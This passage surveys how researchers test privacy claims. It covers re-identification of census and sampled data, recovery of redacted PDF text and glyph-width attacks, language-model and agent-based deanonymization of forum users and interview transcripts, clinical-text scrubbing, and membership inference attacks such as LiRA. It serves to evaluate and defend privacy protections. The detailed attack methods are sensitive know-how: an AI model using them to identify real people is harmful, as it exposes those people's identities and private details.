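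Publishers who release only a sample can still argue that a matching record might belong to someone else who shares the target's details. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) showed in *Estimating the Success of Re-identifications in Incomplete Datasets Using Generative Models* that an attacker can calculate how likely that is. They fit a statistical model to the sample to learn how common each value is and which values tend to occur together, then use it to estimate p, the probability that a random person has the target's combination of details. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else shares that combination is (1 − p)^(n−1). If p is one in a billion and the country has 330 million people, the target is unique with a probability of 72%, and a match is right about 85% of the time.

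"Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models" presents a model that distinguished unique people from others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97 in tests on 210 populations. The paper estimates that 99.98% of Americans would be correctly re-identified in any dataset using 15 demographic attributes. This refutes the argument that releasing only a sample of the records is enough to make them anonymous. But the attacker must already know all 15 attributes, which a data broker might and a curious neighbour probably would not.

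### The 2010 census

Some organisations publish only totals, assuming that counts don't reveal information about individuals. The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. Before publishing them, it swapped some households between areas to confuse attackers. It still treated the individual records as confidential after the swapping.

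In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), most of them current or former Census Bureau staff, rebuilt the individual census records from 34 of the published tables. Every count in a table is an equation that the hidden records must satisfy. If one table shows that a block has four White residents, and another shows that one of them is a man aged 67 to 69, the block's records must include four White people, one of them a man in that age range. The team used a solver to find a set of records that satisfied all the equations, giving each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

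In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected to earlier results from this work, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables. Abowd and colleagues responded by computing how much any two reconstructions could differ. With ages grouped into 38 bands, only one set of records was possible in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can run the same check because it requires only the public tables.

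The team then tried to put names to the records by matching them on block, sex and age with commercial files from around 2010, which listed people's names, addresses and birth dates. For each match, they read the person's race and ethnicity from the record. They then checked the results against the confidential census responses.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, had already criticized the early results for not being compared with guessing. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed people matched a real person on the same block by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks filled with people of random age and sex, and found that a randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched someone on a block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the block's most common race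 and ethnicity would be correct for 77.8% of people, so they expected 40.9% to match on all four characteristics by chance. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, showed that predicting the majority race in each block was as precise as the Bureau's attack.

Abowd and colleagues included such guesses in their final study. The table shows how often each method gave the right race and ethnicity for people in the commercial files.

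| Method | Everyone | Unique people who differ from their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Guessing the block's most common answer | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's mix | 39.9% | 20.9% |

The second column covers people in the fully determined blocks who were the only resident of their sex and age band and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one in their block.

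As the critics said, the attack did worse overall than simply guessing the majority, but an average over everyone is the wrong test. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, someone who guesses "White" every time is right about nine people. That guess would be right about any one of them even if that person had never answered the census, so it reveals nothing from their forms. Without the tenth person's form, the tables would contain no Asian resident, so if an attacker gets that person's race right from the tables, the information came from their own census form.

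The ideal comparison would rerun the whole census without each person in turn. That is not feasible, so the team used guesses instead. The 3.3% from majority guessing makes the attack look better than it should, because a majority guess is bound to fail for people outside the majority. Proportional guessing is fairer, and the attack still beats it by about 75 percentage points. A guess based on surnames might narrow the gap further, but the team did not test one.

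The 95.4% figure also depends on good outside information. It counts only people whom the commercial files placed on the right block. Just 37% of the records in those files matched a census record on person, block, sex and age band, and a real attacker could not tell which ones did. The figure therefore applies to an attacker who already knows where the target lived in 2010, as a landlord or an employer might. The team modelled such an attacker by taking names, addresses, ages and sexes from the census itself. The same kind of blocks contained 3.4 million unique people who differed from their neighbours. The attack produced an answer for 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million.

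Ruggles later argued that an attacker would give up on discovering that most of the reconstructed data are wrong. Most of the records are wrong only when judged on exact age, and the block tables mostly give age bands. The reconstructed records matched the original responses 46.6% of the time on exact age and 91.9% on age band. Ruggles and Van Riper have a better point when they question the harm, since race and age are often easy to find elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues reply that the same method could expose same-sex marriages or adopted children, but they did not test this.

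When the team applied the Bureau's 2020 protections, which add random noise to the counts, to the 2010 data, the attack's precision for the same vulnerable group fell to 21.7%, about the same as proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households instead left precision at 76.4%. On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department banned such noise in all Census Bureau data products, effective immediately, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). Johnson and Bowen warn in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau back towards its 1980 methods, which the Bureau itself had found insufficient.

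### Data de-identified to a standard

Defenders of de-identification object that the best-known attacks were on poorly protected data. The Massachusetts file contained full birth dates, and Netflix had done little beyond removing names. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) examined this objection and found 14 attacks, which re-identified 26% of records on average, with a confidence interval from 5% to 48%. In only two of the 14 had the publisher followed an existing standard for de-identification. The one of those two that involved health data re-identified 0.013% of the records, or about two in 15,000.

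El Emam and colleagues concluded in their review that the evidence was too thin to judge whether proper de-identification works, though people who share health data sometimes cite the review as proof that it does. The one attack on well-prepared data had little success, which is encouraging, but a different attacker with better outside files might have done more. The published attacks are also a poor guide to how often attacks succeed, because researchers tend to choose vulnerable data and criminals do not publish. Census Bureau staff were able to reconstruct the records behind the 2010 census tables even though the tables complied fully with the Bureau's own rules.

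### What expert judgement is worth

Many kinds of data have faced few realistic attacks, so publishers ask experts to judge the risk. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues did this for brain scans in November, in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026). The first author invited colleagues, who invited others, and everyone who took part became a co-author. They listed the kinds of data that researchers share and rated each from 1 to 5 on the likelihood of re-identification and, separately, on whether it could single a person out. Small groups then discussed the results and revised some ratings.

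They classed only one of 34 data types as identifiable: unaltered MRI or CT images of the head, from which software can rebuild the face. They called 20 types distinctive, meaning that the data could single someone out but would be hard to link to a name. They rated the other 13 as low likelihood. Judging by the scans alone, they concluded that researchers could share between 38% and 67% of the types with minimal restrictions.

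The experts argue mainly that no public database links brain scans to names. This is reasonable, but it will hold only until someone builds such a database. The ratings also leave out visible abnormalities and the ages, diagnoses and other details that usually accompany scans.

Pernet and colleagues cite measurements that are more informative than a rating. After software had removed the face from a scan, a matching program picked the right person 9.6% of the time from 157 candidates, 0.8% from 6,500, and 0.03% from 865,000. An attacker with no idea who the person is would therefore almost always fail. But the program did about 15 times better than chance with the smallest pool and about 260 times better with the largest, so the altered scans still carried information about identity. An attacker who could narrow the candidates to one hospital's patients would have much better odds.

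In the first round, some experts judged whether an attacker could name the person, while others judged whether the scan was unique. For maps of brain activity during a task, the median rating was 1, "no risk", but individual ratings varied widely. A four-person discussion group later lowered one rating for a light-based scanning method from 3 to 2. Pernet and colleagues also complain that imaging papers often claim "identification" when they have shown only that scans are distinctive. The same caution applies to the 95% figure for phone locations, since nobody in that study linked a record to a name.

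Such a panel can identify which data to test first and which assumptions a claim depends on. Its agreement is weak evidence that an attack would fail, particularly because the organisers sought experts in scanning methods, not in attacking data. Face recognition vendors in 2003 were also experts, and they agreed that nobody could rebuild a face from a template. Pernet and colleagues warn against reading a low rating as zero risk.

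### Synthetic data

Instead of releasing real records, a publisher can train a generator on them and release the synthetic records it produces. Vendors often support such a release with a distance test. They measure the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record, and do the same for real records kept out of training. The release passes if the synthetic records are no closer to the training records than the held-out ones are.

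Measuring the distance between generated and real records can detect only near copies. Suppose a generator added 40 years to every patient's age and multiplied every income by ten. None of its records would be close to a real one, but anyone who worked out the rule could recover all the real records. Real generators leak in less obvious ways, for example by producing a rare combination of diseases more often because one patient had it. An average distance can also miss the few people whose records the generator did copy, since one copied patient among 100,000 barely changes it.

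A close match between a synthetic record and a real one does not prove a leak. In a file with only a few columns, many synthetic records will match real ones by chance, just as random guesses matched people on census blocks. A close match is more worrying when the data are detailed. Pernet and colleagues classed synthetic brain scans as distinctive when they are the same type as the training scans, because a generator can memorise an image. They advise publishers to check for memorised images.

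Yao, Krčo and colleagues tested several kinds of generator in *The DCR Delusion* (2025) and found that synthetic datasets that passed distance tests were still highly vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-Based Privacy Metrics* (2025), Ganev and De Cristofaro used the test results themselves to reconstruct training records. Their attacker could run the generator and see the test results for its output, and recovered at least 78% of the most unusual records. A customer of a service that offers both the generator and the tests could do this, but someone with only the published file could not.

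A better test is for the publisher to train the generator with and without one person's record, preferably an unusual one, and check whether an attacker can tell from the output which version produced it.

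## Testing redacted documents and text with the names removed

When courts, hospitals and government departments release documents, they usually black out the names or replace them with a label such as "[PERSON]". A hidden name can still be recovered in three ways. It may remain in the file under the black box, the spacing of the visible letters may show which names fit the gap, or the rest of the text may describe the person in enough detail for a reader to identify them.

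### Text left in the file

A PDF can store words and shapes as separate objects. If someone draws a black rectangle over a name, the letters stay in the file, and anyone can copy them and paste them into another program. Trying this is the simplest test of a redacted file.

On December 19, 2025, the US Justice Department released 4,085 PDFs about the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Within days, people reported that they could read blacked-out passages by copying and pasting them. Reporters did the same, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, traced several of the reports to older court exhibits, including one from a lawsuit against JPMorgan Chase, rather than to the new release. In the new files he sampled, the department had turned each page into an image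 and blackened the pixels, so there was no text underneath to copy.

Copying and pasting is not a complete test, because a PDF can also contain earlier versions of a page and details of how the file was made. Wyatt found a record of the department's software and processing times that ordinary PDF readers do not display. That record was harmless, but an author's name could survive in the same way. Two common inspection tools reported different PDF versions for more than 3,600 files, because one did not account for later changes to the file. A tester should therefore use more than one tool.

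Inspecting the file will not reveal a name that the redactor overlooked. The German broadcaster DW later found details in the department's online Epstein library that identified survivors.

### Letter positions

Properly deleting a name still leaves a gap, and in most fonts its width depends on the letters that filled it. In Times New Roman, "martian", "templar" and "mineral" are equally wide, so any of them could fill the same gap, but "cat" could not. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023) used this in an attack that tries each name from a list in the gap and discards those that would have put the surrounding letters in different positions.

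PDFs saved from Microsoft Word reveal more about redacted text than its width. Word's measurements of letters differ slightly from those of the font in the PDF. The difference builds up along each line, and whenever it gets too large, Word shifts a letter slightly to correct it. The shifts after a black box therefore depend partly on the letters under it.

Bland and colleagues estimate that a typical Word document leaks about 13 bits of information about a redacted surname. That shrinks a list of candidates by a factor of about 8,000 (2¹³), which is enough to pick out one employee of a large company. They also say the leak reduces 3.9 million combinations of initial and surname to about 200, although dividing by 2¹³ gives about 480.

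Some surnames are much more common than others, so an attacker can do better by choosing the most common one that fits. In simulations with a list of 151,671 American surnames, this guess was right 81% of the time for text in Calibri saved from an older version of Word, and 59% for Times New Roman. With Times New Roman and no shifts, as in a PDF from Google Docs, it was right 28% of the time. Without layout information, the best guess would be Smith, which is right for fewer than one American in a hundred.

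The team also recovered more than 300 names from real public documents. Of 11 redaction products they examined, two left the full text in the file, and the other nine preserved at least the approximate width of the gap.

Turning the page into an image makes the measurements less precise but does not remove the leak. Fixed-width fonts reveal only the number of letters, which gives about three bits of information for a surname. Wyatt points out that readers can count the hidden letters this way in some of the Epstein files. A publisher can prevent the attack by changing the width of the gap and removing the small shifts. The attack can only confirm names already on the attacker's list, so it works on one or two words but not on a whole paragraph.

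### Clues in the remaining text

Even if the file and the layout reveal nothing, a document may say that its subject is a 37-year-old kidney specialist in Brisbane. A patient investigator could always follow up such clues, but few people were worth the trouble. Lermen and colleagues automated the work with language models. Their attack does for ordinary prose what the Netflix attack did for film ratings, in four steps:

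1. A language model reads what an account has posted and summarises the clues to its owner's identity, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, much as face templates are similar for pictures of one person. The program retrieves the closest candidates, 15 or 100 depending on the experiment.
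3. A language model compares these candidates with the target and picks the best match or none.
4. The program ranks the matches by confidence and drops those below a chosen threshold, so that the attack abstains when it is unsure.

To score the attack, the team needed accounts whose owners they already knew. They made three test sets:

- They found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. After removing names and links from the forum accounts, they had the attack look for each person among about 89,000 forum users.
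- They took 9,781 people who discussed films in Reddit's main film forum and in a smaller one, and treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts.
- They split other Reddit users' comments into two periods at least a year apart. The attack had to match 5,000 earlier accounts with the right ones among 10,000 later accounts.

At 90% precision, the attack identified up to 68% of people, while the best method without a language model identified almost none. The table shows what each step contributed in the Hacker News test.

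| Method | People found at 90% precision | People found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix attack, adapted | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method was at a disadvantage in this test because it used 332 yes-or-no facts, such as employers and programming languages, instead of full summaries. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores gave little indication of which matches to trust. The film test was a fairer comparison, since both methods started from the same list of films and ratings. In that test, the new attack found 2.8% of people at 99% precision and the old one found none. The new attack worked much better on people who had written more. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both forums, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more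 in both.

### Why the candidate pool matters

An attacker makes more mistakes when choosing among more people. In the Hacker News test, the attack found 68.3% of people at 90% precision when there were 1,000 candidates and 55.2% when there were 89,000. For a million candidates, Lermen and colleagues project about 45% in this test and about 35% for the Reddit accounts split by date, though they warn that such projections are rough.

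The pool may also not contain the target at all. In the results above, every search had a right answer, whereas a real attacker will often look for someone who has no account on the other site, and then any match is wrong. The effect on precision is:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who are in the pool. Of those targets, the attack matches a share R correctly and a share W to the wrong person. F is the share of targets outside the pool whom it matches to someone. Suppose R is 50%, W is 5% and F is 1%. Precision is then 91% if every target is in the pool, but 32% if only one in a hundred is.

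An attacker can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one target in 10,000 were in the pool, the attack would still find about 9% of those present at 90% precision. This estimate is much less certain than their other results. By the formula, F would have to be about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 absent targets. Even if the attack matched none of them, the true F could be as high as six in 10,000, which would put precision below 2%.

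The people in the Hacker News test had also linked their accounts to their real names, so they were not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that the attack would probably identify fewer people if they were more careful, but argue that it should not make more false matches, because it can abstain.

In another version, with no fixed pool, an AI agent searched the open web for the person behind a profile. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 each.

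### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. In 125 of the interviews, scientists described a recent research project, often in enough detail for a reader to recognise the resulting paper.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models to look for those papers. One model picked out 24 transcripts that seemed to discuss published work, and an agent then searched the web for each publication. The agent reported very high confidence in seven cases. Li compared the transcripts with the publications and accepted six matches, or a quarter of the 24 transcripts and about 5% of all the scientists. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

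Finding the paper does not always identify the speaker. Some of the six publications were single-author theses, but a paper with several authors only narrows the choice. Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 of the transcripts. It named 11 people, and the team judged nine of the names correct. No one has checked either count with the scientists.

In the case that Li rejected, the paper was apparently still under review. Once a journal publishes the paper, the unchanged transcript may identify the scientist, so a claim about released text also needs a date.

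When Li reported the findings, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By that account, Anthropic had never claimed that the scientists were unidentifiable. But its interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which many would take as a promise of anonymity.

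### Court rulings

*Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2024), an earlier study, was much more reassuring. The team tested whether language models could name the people in anonymized Swiss court rulings. The models could often name people in Wikipedia articles from which the team had removed the names, but even the best models struggled with the rulings. The team concluded that the risk of re-identification was minimal "for now" in the vast majority of cases.

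A model may identify the subject of a Wikipedia article because its training data included text about that person. The data probably included little or nothing about the parties to an ordinary lawsuit. Since 2024, attackers have been able to use agents that search the web and check what they find, so they depend less on a model's training data. They still need a public source that matches the document, such as the papers scientists publish about projects they describe in interviews. Most people in a tenancy dispute have published nothing about it.

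Later tests on European Court of Human Rights judgments confirm that an attacker's success depends heavily on what other documents they have. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025), a program ranked 127 possible people for each judgment. Using only the masked text, it put the right person in its top ten 28% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. This rose to about 60% when the attacker's background documents included the original judgment.

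In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to pick the name of a person in one of these judgments from ten candidates. It was right 99.5% of the time with the original text, 34% when a label replaced each name, and 11% when a realistic false name did, where guessing would give 10%. False names probably lowered the score further because they interfere with the model's recall of the published case. An attacker can remove this extra protection by replacing every false name with a label, which the team confirmed reproduces the labelled version exactly, so the 34% applies to both methods.

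None of these newer tests let an agent search the web for the parties to a ruling. A court that wants to rely on the Swiss result should first repeat the study with such an agent.

### Scoring tools by who can still be identified

Many organisations remove names with automatic scrubbing tools. Developers usually score such a tool by the share of identifying details it catches, which gives every detail equal weight. A tool that deletes a person's sex from a document but misses the date of birth gets the same score as one that does the opposite, although a date of birth narrows the search for that person far more.

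In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) scored 12 text-scrubbing tools by whether an attacker could still identify the person described. They took realistic combinations of details from US census data, added invented names and addresses, and had a language model write texts containing them. After each tool scrubbed the texts, another language model tried to infer the missing details. The attack succeeded if it recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or a combination of details that fewer than five Americans were likely to share.

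The risk of re-identification was 44% when the details appeared in a standard form in the original text and 69% when they appeared in unusual forms. When the text only implied the details, most tools failed to reduce the risk. Microsoft's Azure tool reduced the risk most overall, but often by also deleting harmless text. Tools based on language models removed identifying details more precisely but needed more computation.

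These percentages do not apply to ordinary documents, because the benchmark is weighted towards people who are easy to single out and, by design, includes the details that single them out. Like the study of phone locations, the test measures only how distinctive those details are and does not go as far as finding anyone.

Pattern matching also protects other kinds of secrets less well than methods that interpret the text. In *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, Grötzner and Tippe tested ways of cleaning prompts before a company sends them to an outside AI service. Pattern-matching tools neutralised less than 5% of the risks to trade secrets, while a language model that followed written privacy rules neutralised 90%.

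### Two verdicts on clinical text

Two studies in 2026 tested medical notes and came to opposite conclusions. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, argue that removing the 18 kinds of identifiers listed in US health privacy rules no longer protects patients. Maier and colleagues tested German text, and in October Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, a blog post named after their study, wrote that pseudonymizing clinical text "has become very safe" if enough detectors work together. (Pseudonymizing means replacing names and other identifiers with stand-ins.)

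Jiang and colleagues used 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They scrubbed the notes with a standard tool and trained a small language model to infer six facts from what remained: the patient's sex, borough, insurance type and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, plus the year and month of the note. The attacker then searched a database for patients who matched the inferred facts and picked one at random.

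The model inferred sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. Its AUC for the borough was 0.78 with scrubbed notes and 0.83 with the originals, so scrubbing had removed little of the information about where patients lived. With the diagnosis alone, the AUC was still 0.59. In the best setting, the full attack picked the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common value of each fact, which was right at most 0.0091% of the time.

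Maier and colleagues combined 13 programs that detect identifiers and replaced everything that any of them flagged. In 400 German discharge letters, this missed only one of 2,800 mentions of a person. They then tried to link different documents about the same person by the words surrounding each mention, first with a fixed method and then with one trained on examples. They ran the same test on 58,636 e-mails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The table shows how often the attack ranked the right person first.

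| Documents | Original text | After replacement, fixed method | After replacement, trained method | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge letters | 2.73% | 0% | 0.71% | 0.48% |
| Enron e-mails | 71.98% | 0.93% | 3.94% | 0.03% |

Maier calls a rate of 0.71% very safe, although it is about twice the rate that Jiang and colleagues consider unacceptable. But Maier's German figure amounts to one success in about 138 attempts with 207 candidates, which is what guessing would produce. The New York figure from Jiang and colleagues is small but far above guessing, so the notes did reveal something about who the patients were.

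The attack's failure on the German discharge letters after replacement is weak evidence of protection, because it linked only 2.73% of people even in the original text. More than half of the people appeared in only one document, and discharge letters are worded much the same for everyone. Maier and colleagues themselves attribute the low figures more to the letters than to the protection.

The e-mails are a better test because the attack linked 72% of people before identifiers were replaced. Replacing them cut that to between 1% and 4%, although the trained method still did 146 times better than chance. The drawback is that the detectors also flagged 38% of the words that were not identifiers. When the team replaced only what at least two detectors had flagged, the number of names left in the e-mails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the fixed method linked five times as many people.

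The two studies also tested different ways to identify a patient. Maier and colleagues looked for missed names, patterns in how often names occur and similar wording. They did not test the New York study's only method, which was to infer a patient's borough or insurance and look for a match in a database. That method works on notes that contain no names, so better name detection would not have stopped it.

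The New York attack requires a database covering every patient, including when each note was written, which an insurer might have but a stranger would not. Jiang and colleagues apply their 0.34% rate to 278 million urban Americans and conclude that more than 800,000 could be exposed, but a rate measured on one hospital's patients would fall in a pool that large. However, their model was small and of a type introduced in 2018, and a current one might infer more.

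The failure rate depends on what is counted. The system missed one mention of a name in 2,800, but 9.5% of the letters still contained some identifier that it was meant to replace, such as a place or an organisation. It left dates unchanged by design. The researchers had inserted the names themselves, so they knew where each one was. With real notes, testers rely on an answer key that people or programs have prepared, and *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that such keys miss identifiers too.

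### Stating how many candidates remain

A publisher deciding whether to release a particular document needs more than an average success rate. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, propose reporting how many people the attacker cannot rule out. The publisher runs the attack on documents whose subjects it knows. For each one, it adds up the probabilities the attacker gives to the candidates, from the most likely down to the right person. With 99 test documents and a confidence level of 90%, the 90th smallest total is the cut-off. For a new document, the publisher adds up the probabilities in the same order and lists every candidate whose running total is within the cut-off. If only three people remain, the publisher can hold the document back or redact more.

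The list will contain the right person at least 90% of the time on average, though not necessarily for every kind of document. The guarantee assumes that the new documents resemble the test documents and that the right person is in the pool. It also covers only the attacker that the publisher tested, so the publisher would have to repeat the calibration for a new model or a newer copy of the web. A weak attacker produces long lists too, so a publisher could get a reassuring number by testing a poor attack.

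## Testing whether a record was used to train a model

A hospital can train a diagnostic model on its patients' records and release the model without the records. Outsiders can then get only predictions from it, and the hospital might claim that nobody can use the model to learn anything about a particular patient. Membership inference is the most basic test of that claim. The attacker usually has the patient's record already and tries to find out whether the hospital trained the model on it.

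Finding out that a person's record was used to train a model can reveal a diagnosis. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well a cancer treatment will work. Its developers trained it on cancer patients, so anyone whose blood test is in the training data has cancer. If a model was trained on the general population, knowing that someone's record was included may be harmless. Outside medicine, authors want to know whether a company trained on their books, and researchers want to know whether a model has already seen the questions they use to test it.

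### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game between a referee and an attacker:

1. The referee flips a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model on a dataset that includes a certain record. On tails, the referee leaves the record out.
2. The attacker receives the record and access to the model.
3. The attacker guesses heads or tails.

An attacker who ignores the model will be right half the time, so 50% accuracy is the baseline. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant of the test that needs less computation. The referee trains only one model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a new record from the same source.

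*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of data leakage. Someone who could extract a patient's record from a model, but not from one trained without it, could also tell that the record was in the training data. But someone who can tell that a record was in the training data can't necessarily extract it, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They picked the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be in a small language model's training data, and 713 of them were. They then gave the model the beginning of each text to see whether it would produce the rest. Even for the easiest of the 713 to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of getting the rest of the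 text.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Training pushes a model towards the right answers for its training records, so it tends to be slightly more confident about them than about new ones. The simplest attack therefore flags every record on which the model is very confident. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of photographs for which the model gave the right answer most confidently, only 48% were in the training data, which is slightly worse than random guessing. Many of these photographs were so easy that a model would classify them confidently even without training on them.

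The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues developed, corrects for this by estimating how confident a model would be about one particular record in each case:

1. The attacker trains many reference models on data similar to the target's, half of them with the record and half without.
2. The attacker notes the probability p that each model gives to the record's correct answer, and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
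3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. The attacker gets φ from the target model and computes how much better the first distribution explains it than the second:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here N is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². A large Λ means the record was probably in the training data.

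Suppose that φ averages 3 in models trained with a patient's X-ray and 1 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target model is 97% confident, φ is 3.5 and Λ is about 20, which is good evidence that the hospital used the X-ray. For an X-ray that is easier to classify, the averages might be 5 and 4. The same 97% confidence would then give a Λ of about 0.37, which is slight evidence that the hospital did not use it. An attack that applies one threshold to every X-ray would treat these two cases the same.

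At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training photographs in the ten-class test and 27.6% in a harder test with a hundred classes. The simple confidence attack identified practically none in either test. In the ten-class test, LiRA was right 63.8% of the time overall and the confidence attack 59.4%, so comparing average accuracy would have missed most of the difference.

The attacker needs to query the target model only once, so a limit on queries would not stop this attack, though it would stop some attacks on face templates. Most of the computing time goes into the reference models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 of them at about six minutes each, or roughly a day in total. A newer version of the attack needs only one or two.

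Developers can also estimate the risk without running an attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio between a model's average error on new data and its average error on training data. This ratio is easy to compute and can serve as a warning sign, but it cannot show which people are exposed because it is based on averages over all records.

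### Patients hidden by the average

Knolle and colleagues measured the risk to each patient separately. They used seven medical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, eye scans, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that about 100 models had seen any given patient and 100 had not. They could then calculate an AUC for a single record:

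AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

For the invented X-ray with averages of 3 and 1, the AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Each patient received the score of their most exposed record, because an attacker who recognises one record knows the patient was in the data.

Across all records, the attack did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a small group of patients who were far more exposed, some with an AUC close to 1. With 100 models on each side, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04, so chance alone would not bring even the highest score among several hundred thousand records near 0.95.

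Knolle and colleagues report that giving the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, the usual remedy, also failed to show how exposed these patients were. They recommend that developers report the attack's success for each person. Developers need that kind of evidence to claim that a model protects "every patient."

The most exposed records often came from small groups. A model can learn what a typical mammogram looks like from thousands of others, but it has few examples of an unusual one, so it is more likely to memorise it. Images with findings suspicious for cancer were about 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of mammograms as in the whole dataset, even though the researchers had trained the models only to judge breast density. In the emergency department data, records of patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes, were more than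 twice as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset.

The size of the exposed group also depended on the model. The table shows the results for the skin photographs.

| Model | Image size in pixels | Share of photographs with an AUC of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Small conventional network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger conventional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
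| Same vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

The last two rows describe the same type and size of network, so the biggest jump came with more detailed images, although Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to larger models. The risk also rose with model size on one of the chest X-ray datasets, where it was generally lower. The skin dataset does not identify patients, so the team had to count each photograph as a different person.

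These scores are for an attacker who has the patient's full record, as another hospital or an insurer might. The attack was usually less successful when the attacker had only part of the record. Some emergency patients remained highly exposed even to an attacker who knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

### Tests that measured dates and style

Membership tests are harder to run on large language models because few companies publish their training data, and training even one reference model can be very expensive. Many researchers therefore assembled test sets after a model was trained, combining texts that were probably in its training data with texts too new to have been included. These test sets violate the requirement that both kinds of record come from the same source.

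Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate the training data from the other data in eight published test sets without using the model. Their "blind" methods used only dates, words or characters that were more common in one group than in the other. These methods did better than the best published attack on all eight sets. The table shows four examples.

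| Test set | What gave the training data away | Allowed false positive rate | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and after 2023 | Words linked to the period | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Old books from Project Gutenberg | Details such as the format of a web link in the preface | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Image captions | Characters that a translation program never produces | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
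| Research papers from February and March 2023 | Topics that had become more or less common | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For the Wikipedia pages, simply checking whether a page mentioned any date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of the training pages, more than the best attack did. The image captions show how hard it is to repair such a test set. They were selected to be hard to tell apart on average, but the new captions had been machine-translated into English, so they lacked some unusual characters that a few of the training captions contained.

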